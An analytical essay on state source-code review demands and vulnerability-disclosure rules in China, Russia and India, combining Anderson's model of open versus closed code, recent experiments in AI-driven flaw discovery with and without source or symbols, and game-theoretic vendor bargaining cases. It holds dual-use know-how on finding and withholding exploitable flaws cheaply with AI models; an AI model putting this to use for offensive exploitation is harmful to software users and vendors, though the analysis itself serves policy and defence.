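The Ministry of State Security also has a separate database, which predates the rule. Private security companies supply it with flaws as a condition of becoming "technical support units". There were 15 such companies in 2016 and 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership requirements that the companies must provide at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical. Outsiders cannot check how many they actually submit, because the public database credits other sources. The Wire China (2025) reports that 12 of 19 companies in Microsoft's early-warning programme appear on public lists as technical support units.

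It is less certain what the ministry does with the flaws. In 2017 Recorded Future compared when the American and Chinese databases published 300 flaws, and concluded that the ministry probably assessed serious ones for use in its own operations before publishing them. One flaw in Microsoft Office appeared in the Chinese database 57 days after the American one, and a Chinese hacking group was exploiting it in the meantime. The example is suggestive, but Recorded Future deliberately picked flaws with unusual delays or a known link to Chinese hackers, so its sample cannot be used to estimate how common the practice was. The sample also predates the 48-hour rule.

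The clearest change since the rule took effect is that China publishes far fewer flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. CNCERT/CC's database of these flaws listed a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 and only ten in 2022. If the ministry had been passing reports on to manufacturers, the flaws should have appeared in the database once the manufacturers fixed them. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting its own flaws to the ministry but receiving no reports in return, and that it was hearing about far fewer flaws from China than before. This account is weak evidence because it comes from a single anonymous company, but it is consistent with the drop in database entries.

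Evidence of attacks is weaker. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the rule was a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso point out that Microsoft had less than a year of data. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2022), which advises Congress, stated as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. That is probably true, given the ministry's access and mission, but the public data don't show how often it happens.

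The United States, like China, keeps some flaws secret for intelligence purposes, and it has a formal process for deciding which ones to disclose. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes that process as generally favouring disclosure. The larger difference from China is that American companies report flaws to the government voluntarily.

The Chinese rule resembles a compulsory source-code review in that vendors must give the state information that could help an attacker in order to do business. In one respect it exposes them more, because the state receives confirmed flaws without having to look for them. But the rule covers only flaws that companies have discovered, so a government that wanted to find ones the vendor had missed would still gain from reading the code.

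The rule may also limit the confidentiality that a reviewer in China can promise. Cary and Del Rosso believe that people who find flaws in another company's code must report them too. They cite Alibaba Cloud, which Chinese regulators punished in 2021 for failing to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program. If they are right, a Chinese laboratory that found a flaw while reviewing code in a foreign vendor's clean room would have two days to tell the ministry, whatever its non-disclosure agreement required.

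## How much source code helps someone looking for flaws: theory and experiment

The record of attacks is not enough to determine how dangerous source-code reviews are. Another way to assess the danger is to examine how much faster people and machines find flaws when they can read the code.

Opinions differ widely. Steve Quane of Trend Micro thought even a minute's look at source code was dangerous. He told Reuters that his company employed people who could quickly spot a usable flaw just by examining the code. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2017) wrote in *HP Shared ArcSight Source Code with Russians* that if everyone has a product's code and the product's security does not depend on secrecy, there is "no advantage in getting a copy".

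HPE had shown ArcSight's code to a Russian laboratory but not to the public, and Schneier criticised the company for this. He and Quane disagree mainly about the remedy. Quane's company kept its code closed, while Schneier wanted critical infrastructure to move to open-source software, which anyone can check. Neither estimated how much a single reviewer gains from seeing the code.

### Why openness might make no difference

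Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions, opening a product's code helps attackers and defenders equally. He developed the argument in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*.

Suppose a flaw has a small chance r of showing up in any hour of testing, and the vendor fixes every flaw as soon as someone finds it. The flaw then survives t hours of testing with probability of about e^(−rt). The chance of finding a flaw in the next hour is the sum of r × e^(−rt) over all the flaws in the product.

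Testers tend to find obvious flaws early. After 1,000 hours they will almost certainly have found a flaw that shows up every ten hours on average, but probably not one that shows up every million. In a well-tested product, rare flaws therefore far outnumber common ones. Anderson shows that their density near any rate r is about K/r, where K is lower when the original code is better. Putting this density into the sum cancels the r's, and adding up K × e^(−rt) over all rates gives a chance of failure of K/t after t hours of testing. To halve that chance, testers have to double the total hours they have put in.

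Suppose that people without the source code take λ times as long to find the same flaw. Anderson cites a 1999 estimate by Fenton and Neil that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. Secrecy slows attackers by this factor, but it also slows the customers and independent researchers who test the product. Their t hours of testing find only as many flaws as t/λ hours with the code would, so more flaws remain. Someone with the code would find these at a rate of K ÷ (t/λ), or λK/t. An attacker without the code is λ times slower, which brings the rate back to K/t.

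Here is an example with invented figures, in which K is 10, outsiders have tested the product for 10,000 hours, and λ is 4.

| Who can read the code | What the past testing was worth | Chance of finding a flaw in the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 hours | 0.1% for anyone |
| No outsider | 2,500 hours | 0.1% for anyone |
| One foreign reviewer | 2,500 hours | 0.4% for the reviewer, 0.1% for others |

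The example leaves out the vendor's own engineers, who can always read the code. Anderson thought that tens of thousands of outside testers would soon outweigh them. If the testers do not, every probability in the last two rows is lower, but the reviewer still works four times as fast as an outsider.

Anderson's result requires a large number of independent flaws, testers who find them at random, and immediate fixes. He did not claim that real products meet these conditions, and he wanted people to look for how a particular case departs from them.

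### What a private review changes

A private government review departs badly from these assumptions because only one outside party gets the code. The reviewer searches for flaws at the fast, open rate, while other outsiders have tested the product only at the slow, closed rate, so the factor λ does not cancel out.

Under the same model, if past testing was worth T hours, a reviewer who spends another h hours with the code during a visit can expect to find K × ln(1 + h/T) flaws. With the figures above, a reviewer can expect to find about 1.8 flaws in 500 hours with the source and 0.5 without it.

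But a reviewer who reports these flaws to the vendor, as Echelon says it does, also helps defend the software. In the example, a reviewer who reports everything raises the value of past testing from 2,500 hours to 3,000. This cuts an ordinary attacker's chance of success in the next hour by a sixth, from 0.1% to 0.083%.

This is a good argument for reviews that report everything, but it weakens quickly if the reviewer holds something back. Anderson imagines a product with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours on average to show up. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000, and so has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the attacker's flaw. Real products are less extreme, but a reviewer could report 99 flaws, keep one secret, and reasonably expect the vendor not to find it for some time.

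Anderson also thought that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders. Russian laboratories are paid this way. If he was right, an ordinary certification review helps both sides less than the example suggests, and a state that wanted flaws for its own use would have good reason to send more skilled reviewers.

The early data gave the model only partial support. A 2004 study by Eric Rescorla, which Anderson cites, found that a product's vulnerabilities are used up very slowly as people discover them, as the model predicts. But Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, so by the model's logic it should have been that much more reliable. Instead, both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Anderson suggested that differences in the quality of the code and testing had offset Windows's advantage. If so, code and testing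 quality can matter more than whether the code is open.

### A test with and without the source

AI systems make a controlled comparison easier, because a researcher can give the same system the same task twice and it will not remember the first attempt. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 132 real flaws in open-source applications. Each flaw allowed something that the application's own rules should have forbidden, such as an ordinary user gaining administrator access. The researchers removed names and other clues so that the AI systems would not recognise the software.

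Six AI systems looked for each flaw, once with only the running application and once with a read-only copy of its source code too. They had 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. They succeeded in 11.1% of attempts without the source and 18.1% with it, about 1.6 times as often. Between them, the systems found 36 of the flaws both with and without the source, 22 only with it and 5 only without it. No system found the other 69.

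The benefit depended on the system. GPT-5.4 rose from 11.4% to 25.0%, while Kimi K2.6 rose only from 4.5% to 6.8%. In one case, Kimi identified a missing check in the source code but never tested whether the omission allowed an attack.

The ratio of 1.6 compares success within 20 minutes, not speed, so it is not an estimate of λ. The advantage is still modest, especially since the systems without the source did not have the binary either. A customer who installs a product has the binary, so their ability to find flaws may be closer to a reviewer's than this experiment suggests.

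Identifying the product under attack helped the systems more than providing its source code did. When Yang and colleagues restored the product names and versions for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. A foreign reviewer always has the product's name and version, but so does any other attacker.

The six systems are also less capable than the best current ones. The researchers tried the newer GPT-6 Astra on ten of the hardest flaws, but its provider's safeguards blocked every attempt, so the experiment does not show whether stronger systems need the source less.

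### Finding flaws in binaries

AI has become much better at finding flaws when given the source code. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, language models went from finding under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs produced several dozen findings for under $20,000, or a few hundred dollars each.

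One of these flaws had been in publicly available code for 27 years. This is a problem for Schneier's remedy, because publishing code lets defenders check it but does not ensure that they do. Anderson warned in 2002 that volunteers would probably give a dull component less attention than an enemy government might. AI may help, since it makes dull components easier to check.

AI has also become better at finding flaws in binaries. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, tested their own AI system on 20 Windows components that contained 64 vulnerable functions. It found all 64, while the best conventional analysis tool found at most 35. The researchers also reported 39 previously unknown flaws to Microsoft, which paid them $203,000 in rewards.

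A larger experiment measured the cost of finding flaws without source code. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models 12 parts of the core of Windows, without hints or internet access. The models made 248 findings at an average of $105 each, counting a flaw once for every model that found it. The average ranged from $11 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to $386 for GLM 5.3. Including a further set of trials, the researchers counted 146 distinct flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. Only 21 of these were of the two most serious kinds, which could let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges.

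The lower price does not mean that flaws are cheaper to find in binaries than in source code, because Kim and colleagues used newer models on a different product, and many of their findings were minor. A state could easily afford either price.

The same experiment suggests that source code still helps. Vendors can publish symbols, which are the names of functions and other labels that a binary would otherwise lack. Without them, GPT-6 Sol found 44 flaws, 37% fewer than its average of 70 with them. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 4% to 54%. Source code contains all these names and more, such as the programmers' comments, so a reviewer who has it probably gains at least as much over someone with a binary without symbols.

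In the main comparison, the seven models together found only 58 of the 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft's updates fixed in the same 12 parts of Windows over the nine months.

Looking at the right code was often not enough. In 77 of 110 cases where one model found a lasting flaw, another had already examined the function containing it and reported nothing. This counts against Quane's figure of one minute for the typical reviewer, but he was talking about the best human researchers, and a few of them may well be that quick.

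The models also tended to find different flaws. Only 16 of the 70 lasting flaws in the main comparison were found by more than one model. A government that keeps a flaw to itself therefore has some reason to hope that others will miss it, but it cannot count on this, because more people are searching with better tools. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Patrick Garrity, 2026) lists 18 flaws that software maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

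### Finding has outpaced fixing

Anderson's model assumes that the vendor fixes a flaw as soon as someone finds it, which was never quite true. He cites a 1984 study in which IBM fixed mainframe software bugs the eighth time customers reported them. AI has made this delay more important because it has sped up discovery much more than repair.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented case. In April 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, so they could look for flaws before attackers had similar tools. Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, describes the participants as vendors of critical infrastructure. In Anderson's terms, Anthropic was breaking the symmetry between attackers and defenders in favour of some defenders, while others had to wait.

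Anthropic also runs its own searches of open-source software. By 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they had checked, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck calculated that the company had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

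The true number of fixes is probably higher. In September, Garrity of VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes while its ledger listed 202. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), by the end of November the company reported 629 confirmed fixes for 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, which is still only about one fix for every eight flaws.

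Companies that search their own products seem to do better. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the public figures omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Vendors that face foreign reviews are more like these companies than volunteers who maintain a free program.

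Even so, the delay in fixing flaws weakens the case for reviews that report everything. Developers needed three weeks on average to fix a flaw when Echelon was finding only about 40 a year. If a laboratory with AI tools reports several hundred flaws in one visit, the vendor will probably need much longer. Until the fixes are ready, the host government may have a list of exploitable flaws in a product that other countries use, even if the laboratory acts in good faith.

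### AI inside and outside the clean room

For an attacker with AI, λ mostly affects how much it costs to find a flaw, because a government without the source code can compensate by running its models for longer. Kim and colleagues spent an average of $105 per finding without the source. If the source had made the search five times as fast, it would have saved $84 per finding, which is too little for any state to go to the trouble of demanding a review.

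Source code is more useful when the models can't find a flaw in the binary at a reasonable price, which may be true of many of the 170 vulnerabilities they missed. It also remains useful when a vendor scrambles its binaries to hinder analysis or runs the product on its own servers. For an ordinary installed product, though, refusing a source-code review protects less than it did when Reuters wrote about ArcSight.

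Inside the clean room, AI has the opposite effect, because the review is no longer limited to what a few engineers can read during a visit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the cheapest model per finding in the Windows experiment, has open weights, so a visitor could run it on a computer in the room without an internet connection. If AI tools raised the work done in one visit from 500 hours to the equivalent of 50,000, the expected number of flaws found in the earlier example would rise from 1.8 to about 30.

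The vendor can reduce this by using the same tools before the visitors arrive. In the example, if the vendor first searched for the equivalent of 50,000 hours and fixed every flaw it found, the visitors would find about 7 flaws instead of 30. The vendor should probably use several models, since each tends to find flaws that the others miss.

For the vendor, AI tools also have one advantage over human reviewers. The vendor can insist that visitors run their tools on its computers, and can keep a copy of all the tools' output. It could then fix any flaws listed there, even if the visitors didn't report them. A host government that wanted to keep some of the flaws to itself would presumably object.

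## How vendors and governments bargained: cases compared

In early 2016 the antivirus maker Symantec adopted a policy of refusing source-code reviews that governments demanded as a condition of market access. Its competitor McAfee let Russian reviewers examine its source code until some time in 2017, according to Reuters' *McAfee’s Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber Warfare* (2017). A vendor facing such a demand has to weigh the danger of a review and guess what its competitors will do and whether the government will back down. Cases from Russia, China and India give some idea of how vendors responded.

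### Two vendors and one demand

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Two foreign vendors each sell 100 a year in a country whose government wants to review their source code. Complying costs a vendor 20, which stands for the risk that reviewers will leak or exploit what they see. If one vendor complies and the other refuses, the government shuts out the refuser, and the complier picks up 50 of the lost sales. If both refuse, there is a probability p that the government backs down and both keep their 100. Otherwise both lose the market. Each vendor can expect:

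| | Its rival complies | Its rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | 100 − 20 = 80 | 100 + 50 − 20 = 130 |
| It refuses | 0 | 100p |

A vendor does better by complying, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 80 instead of nothing if the rival complies, and 130 instead of at most 100 if the rival refuses.

Two vendors do better by refusing together than by complying together only if p, the probability that the government backs down, is above 0.8. Complying together gives each vendor a payoff of 80. If p is 0.9, refusing together gives each an expected payoff of 90, but either could do better still by complying while the other refuses. If p is only 0.5, refusing together gives each an expected payoff of 50, so they have no reason to prefer it.

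Neither vendor's payoff includes harm to customers in other countries. If each review did these customers 30 worth of damage, joint compliance would be worth 100 to them and the vendors combined (160 − 60), while joint refusal would be worth 200p. Refusal would then be better for the vendors and these customers combined if p were above 0.5. If p were between 0.5 and 0.8, the vendors would still prefer to comply, even if they could make a binding agreement to refuse, and customers in other countries would be harmed. This calculation leaves out buyers in the host country, who gain from having the products and perhaps from the review.

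### Who accepted and who refused in Russia

Fortune reported that Russia's information technology market was expected to be worth $18.4 billion in 2017. HPE, SAP, Cisco and IBM let Russian reviewers see some of their code. SAP said that it treated all governments the same and that reviews assured Russian customers their software was safe. Roszel Thomsen, a lawyer who helped American companies with Russian import law, said that some companies refused such reviews, while others "look at the potential market and take the risk".

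Symantec's spokeswoman, Kristen Batch, said that protecting customers was more important than "pursuing an increase in market share in Russia". The company could no longer get approval for some of its business products and did minimal business there. McAfee attributed its change of policy to its separation from Intel in April 2017, after which it rewrote its processes to suit its own "business, competitive and threat landscapes". It said it had no evidence that the reviews had caused a security problem. Trend Micro executive Steve Quane told Reuters that the company had refused a review of its network-defence product, TippingPoint, because of the risk to the US government.

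Micro Focus, the British company that bought ArcSight from HPE, called source-code reviews common practice in the industry but said it would restrict reviews by "high-risk" governments and require its chief executive to approve them. HPE said in October 2017 that none of its current products had undergone a Russian review. That statement did not cover ArcSight, which had been reviewed, because HPE had completed its sale in September.

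The four companies that accepted fit the illustration, but Symantec does not. It refused while McAfee was still complying, which in the illustration means giving up 80 for nothing. The likely explanation is that complying costs some vendors far more than 20, since a leaked flaw in a security product could cost a company more in the rest of the world than it earns in Russia. If complying costs 120, a vendor whose rival complies loses 20 by complying too and nothing by refusing. If the rival refuses, complying is worth 30, so refusing is better whenever p is above 0.3.

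Publicity probably gave vendors more to lose by allowing source-code reviews. Reuters' October story about ArcSight prompted Micro Focus to set new limits on them. McAfee disclosed that month that it had stopped the reviews but would not say exactly when, so it may have stopped before the press first named it in June. Security companies with large American customers had the most to lose from such stories.

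There is no sign that any of these refusals changed Russia's requirements. Enough vendors were still complying for Russia to keep them in place. Symantec left most of the Russian market and accepted the loss of business, but it did not present its decision as an attempt to change Russian policy.

### The sanctions exception

In late December 2016, President Obama imposed sanctions on Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) over its alleged part in hacking the presidential election. The sanctions made it a crime for American companies to have any business relationship with the agency, so for about five weeks they could not legally have complied with a demand from it. But companies need the FSB's approval to import products with encryption into Russia, even phones and laptops. Reuters' *Tech Giants Have Been Lobbying to Soften a Ban* (2017) describes how industry groups won an exception.

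The US-Russia Business Council and the American Chamber of Commerce in Russia contacted the embassy in Moscow and the Treasury, State and Commerce departments in January. They did not oppose the sanctions themselves, but argued that the aim was to punish the FSB, not to end American technology exports, and that the ban could also stop sales of cars and medical devices. They pointed out that the ban bound only American companies, so European and Asian ones could still get FSB approval. Alexis Rodzianko, the chamber's president, said that Russian iPhone and iPad users "would all switch to Samsungs".

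Kevin Wolf, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department until 20 January 2017, welcomed any further damage to trade with Russia as part of the punishment, but other officials thought the effect on legitimate trade was too great. State and Treasury staff began working on a change before Obama left office, and on 2 February the Treasury created an exception that let companies keep seeking the FSB's approval. Microsoft and Cisco belonged to groups that lobbied, but both said they had not asked for any change, though Cisco had asked how the sanction applied.

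The US government had forced all the American vendors to refuse together, which they could not easily have arranged themselves. But it could not stop Samsung from complying, so the American vendors expected to end up like the vendor in the illustration that refuses while its rival complies. Their argument was self-interested but sound, and it applies to any ban that a single home government imposes.

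The exception also protected more than source-code reviews. The FSB could demand source code before approving a product, but it may have approved many products without seeing any. Washington could in principle have allowed companies to apply for approval while forbidding them to show their code. Reuters does not mention anyone proposing this, even though American officials were warning companies about the reviews at the time.

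### Three Chinese cases

China asked Apple for source code sometime between 2014 and 2016, and Apple declined, Dawn reported. The company's general counsel, Bruce Sewell, disclosed the refusal to a congressional committee in April 2016. Apple was then resisting the FBI's demand for help unlocking an iPhone, and it suited the company to show that it had also turned down Beijing. Neither China's exact request nor what it threatened is public.

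Apple kept selling iPhones in China after refusing to disclose its source code. The request may never have been a firm condition of sale, or China may have valued the jobs that came with assembling Apple's products. In either case, a vendor that assumes every request is an ultimatum will sometimes disclose more than it needs to.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2015 that IBM, by contrast, had begun letting officials from China's industry ministry look at some of its source code in a clean room. IBM sold to Chinese banks and state bodies, whose purchases the government could influence much more easily than those of millions of phone buyers.

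Six months earlier the Chinese government had suspended a much broader demand. In late 2014 its banking regulator and industry ministry had approved rules on the technology that banks could buy. According to the *New York Times*, suppliers would have had to hand over source code, submit to audits and build backdoors into their products. American business groups protested jointly, and the Obama administration raised the matter with Beijing. In April 2015 the authorities told banks that they were suspending the rules to revise them.

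The bank rules gave foreign suppliers a reason to protest together because they threatened many of them at once, unlike a private request to one company. IBM's concession suggests that China could get from individual vendors some of what the suspended rules would have required of everyone. The two events may not be connected, since the reported IBM review was not confined to banking products. But American trade lawyers still said in 2017 that China sometimes required source-code reviews before it allowed imports of commercial software.

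### India's telecom rules of 2010

India has demanded source code several times. The first demand is the best test of the illustration because Chinese and Western suppliers responded to it differently.

In December 2009, India, worried mainly about Chinese spying, began requiring a security clearance for each order of telecom equipment. Foreign companies were building almost all of its mobile networks. *Tough Indian telecom rules spark foreign backlash* (Kinetz, 2010) reported industry estimates that orders worth $1 billion to $5 billion had stalled by the following summer. Ericsson's quarterly sales in India had fallen by 63%, largely for this reason.

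New Indian licence terms in July 2010 required network operators to make vendors agree to deposit their source code and designs in escrow, allow regular inspections and face blacklisting after a security breach. For a breach, the operator would pay 500 million rupees (about $10.8 million) plus the full value of the contract.

A government spokesman told Kinetz that officials would look at the code only after a breach, but the legal text had no such limit. The Department of Telecommunications' *Amendment to the National Long Distance Service License Agreement* (2010) let government experts inspect, analyse and use the deposited code "at any time" to look for malware and other hazards. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates pointed out that the department could also obtain the code whenever it was satisfied that it needed to. Under these terms, the escrow arrangement came close to giving the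 government its own copy.

PTI (2010) reported that Ericsson called source code its "most valuable asset" and asked for an exemption. Other vendors feared that agreeing would lead more countries to ask for the same. On 27 July, 11 American trade groups asked Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, to intervene. The next day, 20 groups from the United States, Europe and Japan wrote to Indian ministers that the proposals were "a nonstarter".

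The Chinese vendors broke with the others, but reports conflicted on whether ZTE or Huawei had accepted India's rules first. Das Gupta, in *ZTE agrees to abide by new telecom security rules*, reported on 9 August 2010 that ZTE was the first to accept and that Huawei was undecided. CIO reported that Huawei, which had about $300 million of business held up, had accepted and that ZTE was undecided. *Huawei willing to place its software code with government* (Das Gupta, 2019) reports Huawei's chief executive in India, Jay Chen, recalling that in 2010 Huawei had been the "only equipment company" to offer its code in escrow. His account is hard to reconcile with a statement in August 2010 from the operator Tata Teleservices, which said it had ZTE's acceptance in writing. By 2019 Huawei was trying to get into India's 5G networks, so it had reason to recall being more open than its competitors.

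American trade groups worried that their members would lose sales to Chinese competitors willing to share code. ZTE agreed to the terms and got its orders cleared. *India allows telecom imports after 8-month ban* (Kinetz, 2010) reported that India approved orders from Nokia Siemens Networks at the same time, though it was unclear whether that company had agreed to anything. A month later, domain-b's *Huawei to share software code; competitors out-foxed* (2010) still listed Nokia Siemens among the vendors that refused. If that was correct, Nokia Siemens kept selling alongside companies that had complied, despite its refusal.

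India then postponed the rules by 60 days, another 60 and another 100, and never put them into practice. Inside US Trade's *India Scraps Telecom Rules Opposed By U.S., But Some Questions Remain* (2011) quotes an industry source who thought the loss of foreign contracts may have been the main reason India retreated, though foreign pressure also contributed. The source spoke for companies that had opposed the rules, but the explanation is plausible because Indian operators had 621 million subscribers in March 2010, 45% more than a year earlier, and badly needed equipment for new 3G networks.

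The same article raises a practical problem that the illustration leaves out. Telecom products contain components licensed from other companies, and the licences may forbid the vendor to share the components' source code. Some vendors might therefore have been unable to comply fully even if they had wanted to.

The replacement rules were a partial retreat. The Department of Telecommunications' *Amendment to the Unified Access Service License Agreement* (2011) made the contract template, with its escrow terms, optional. It accepted security certificates from international laboratories until the end of March 2013, after which certificates had to come from laboratories in India. But the government kept the right to inspect a supplier's software, design and factories up to twice per order, and it could make the optional terms compulsory later.

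The illustration does not fit India's case because it treats the two vendors as interchangeable. India least trusted the companies most willing to show their code, so their agreement did not allow it to do without Ericsson or Nokia Siemens. Operators also could not easily switch vendors, since doing so could mean rebuilding the network. When a vendor that complies cannot replace one that refuses, the government still needs the one that refuses. A vendor that refuses alone may then expect close to 100p instead of 0, and refusing can be the better choice if p is above 0.8.

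### Network equipment and cameras in 2025

India tried again with a circular dated 17 February 2025 on the submission of source code by equipment manufacturers, which appears in the government list *Security Certification Circulars*. By July the government had dropped the demand, according to *Govt drops demand for telco gear source code* (Grover, 2025). Manufacturers now had to supply only a summary of their own security tests. If officials suspected a flaw during a security breach, the manufacturer would have to hand over full test reports and cooperate with the telecom department's source-code testing unit.

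Grover described the change as a relief for Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco but a setback for Indian equipment makers, which had presumably expected to win orders if the foreign companies refused to show their code. The demand therefore looks partly like industrial policy, whatever its security purpose. It also involved domestic competitors, which the 2010 vendors had hardly needed to consider.

India did not back down on its rules for surveillance cameras. Malaya (2025) reported that the rules cover every internet-connected model made or imported since 9 April 2025, and that makers must submit these cameras to government laboratories before selling them. Officials had met 17 Indian and foreign manufacturers six days before the rules took effect. heise online's *India has surveillance cameras extensively checked before sale* adds that makers must disclose source code as well as hardware and software,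 that Motorola and Bosch are affected, and that requests for a delay failed. India had for years imposed similar checks on cameras bought for public authorities, and the new rules extended them to the whole market.

The security argument was stronger for internet-connected cameras than for most products. Gulshan Rai, a former Indian cybersecurity chief, said anyone could operate them from an "adverse location". But the trade publication asmag reports that the rules also aim to strengthen manufacturing in India. Makers must demonstrate in a laboratory features such as encrypted video and digitally signed firmware, the software built into the camera.

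Buyers had alternatives, which probably explains why the government could ignore the lobbying. Shiv Nadar University's *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other* notes that some Indian agencies had already begun replacing Chinese cameras with Indian, German, Taiwanese and American ones. A camera shortage is also less harmful than a delay to a national mobile network. The scheme continued despite causing bottlenecks. In December 2025 the testing directorate, STQC (2025), was telling applicants to have their test reports validated early to avoid repeat testing.

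### Did India ask for phone makers' code?

Reuters reported on 11 January 2026 that India was considering making 83 phone security standards, dating from 2023, legally binding. A legal note published by Chambers explains that the standards required registered Indian laboratories to review the source code of every component the phone maker had developed, and the maker to supply what the laboratories needed.

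MAIT, the industry body that represents Apple, Samsung and other companies, objected in a confidential paper that Reuters saw. It wrote that source-code review was "not possible" because of secrecy and privacy, and that major countries in the EU, North America, Australia and Africa did not require it. A source told Reuters that MAIT had asked the IT ministry the week before to drop the proposal, TechCentral reported.

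The ministry responded that night through the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY is conducting routine stakeholder consultations on safety and security requirements* (2026), which "refutes" the claim that the government was proposing to force phone makers to share source code and accuses the news organisation of sensationalism. Three days later, MAIT supported the ministry. It said a government memorandum of 18 June 2025 had overruled any earlier reading of the standards as requiring source-code sharing, according to PTI's *No mandate from govt on source code sharing says MAIT* (2026).

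The memorandum is the best guide to what happened. According to *No demand for source code, say phone makers* (2026), a newspaper report reposted by LexisNexis, the amended standard calls for an internal test report that excludes intellectual property but lists the number of flaws at each risk level. The newspaper also noted that the industry's own documents seemed to assume the old wording still applied. If so, MAIT had been privately fighting a requirement that no longer existed, and Reuters had accurately described documents that were out of date.

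Alternatively, the ministry may have kept code review open as an option, and the publicity may have made it easier for both sides to deny it. MAIT's members depend on the ministry's goodwill, so its public statement does not independently confirm the denial. Either way, phones were exempt from the certification scheme at the time. The IT ministry had taken over responsibility from the telecom department and was still discussing which standards were practical. As of early December 2026, no final rule requiring code review appears to have followed.

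Phone makers had some reason to think objecting would work. In early December 2025 India had withdrawn an order to install a state-run security app on every new phone, after complaints from politicians, privacy advocates and technology companies. Jones (2025), in *Indian government uninstalls preloaded security app plan*, called this a "rare policy reversal", so it is limited evidence that other objections would succeed.

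### The cases side by side

| Case | Demand | What the vendor stood to lose | Rival suppliers | Home government's stance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: HPE, SAP, Cisco, IBM | Review before approval | A share of an $18.4 billion market | Each other and non-US vendors | US warned of the risk but allowed dealings with the FSB | Accepted supervised reviews |
| Russia: Symantec, McAfee, Trend Micro | Review before approval | Russian sales if they refused, trust elsewhere if they agreed | Vendors that accepted | US warned of the risk | Refused or stopped, and Russia kept its rules |
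| China, 2014–16: Apple | Source code | Possibly the Chinese phone market | Samsung and Chinese phone makers | Not known | Refused and kept selling |
| China, 2015: IBM | Source-code review | Sales to banks and the state | Chinese and other foreign suppliers | Not known | Allowed a supervised showing |
| China, 2014–15: suppliers to banks | Source code, audits and backdoors | Sales to Chinese banks | Chinese suppliers | US protested | China suspended the rules |
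| India, 2010–11: telecom equipment | Code in escrow, open to government experts | At least $1 billion in stalled orders | ZTE and Huawei, which accepted but which India distrusted | US objected | India made escrow optional |
| India, 2025: telecom equipment | Submission of source code | Sales of routers, switches and similar equipment | Indian manufacturers | Not known | India dropped the demand within months |
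| India, 2025: cameras | Laboratory tests and source code | The whole Indian camera market | Indian and other foreign makers | Not known | India kept the rules |
| India, 2023–26: phones | Laboratory review of source code | The world's second-largest smartphone market | All major makers faced the same demand | Not known | India removed the wording in 2025 and never enforced it |

Governments seem to have backed down when their own companies needed the product soon and had no acceptable substitute. India's operators needed 3G equipment, and Chinese banks relied heavily on foreign computers. Russia also bought foreign technology, but it could hold out because enough foreign vendors agreed to its terms to replace those that refused.

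It is harder to tell how much the vendors' home government mattered. The United States objected to the Indian rules of 2010 and the Chinese bank rules, and both governments retreated. But stalled orders were also putting pressure on the Indian government, and Chinese banks would have had to replace equipment they depended on. American protests may have hastened retreats that were already likely.

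### What economists have found about technology for market access

Economists have studied a similar bargain, in which a country lets foreign companies in if they share technology with local ones. *Quid Pro Quo* (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, 2015) models China's use of this policy and estimates that it had a significant effect on innovation and welfare worldwide. The size of the effect depends on the model, because nobody can observe the world economy without that policy. Companies can accept such terms willingly and still leave others worse off, much as the two vendors do with foreign customers.

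China required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with local companies. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick, Cao and Li, 2020) compared detailed ratings of car quality. The Chinese partners became good at the same things as their foreign partners, more so than Chinese carmakers without that tie. Shared suppliers and workers who changed jobs helped carry knowledge from the foreign carmakers to their Chinese partners.

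A code review in a clean room offers neither of these channels, so reviewers are unlikely to learn enough to build a rival product. India's 2010 rules were closer to the joint ventures. They would have let operators modify a vendor's code after a breach, and American exporters feared that operators would use the code to develop competing products.

### Missing cases

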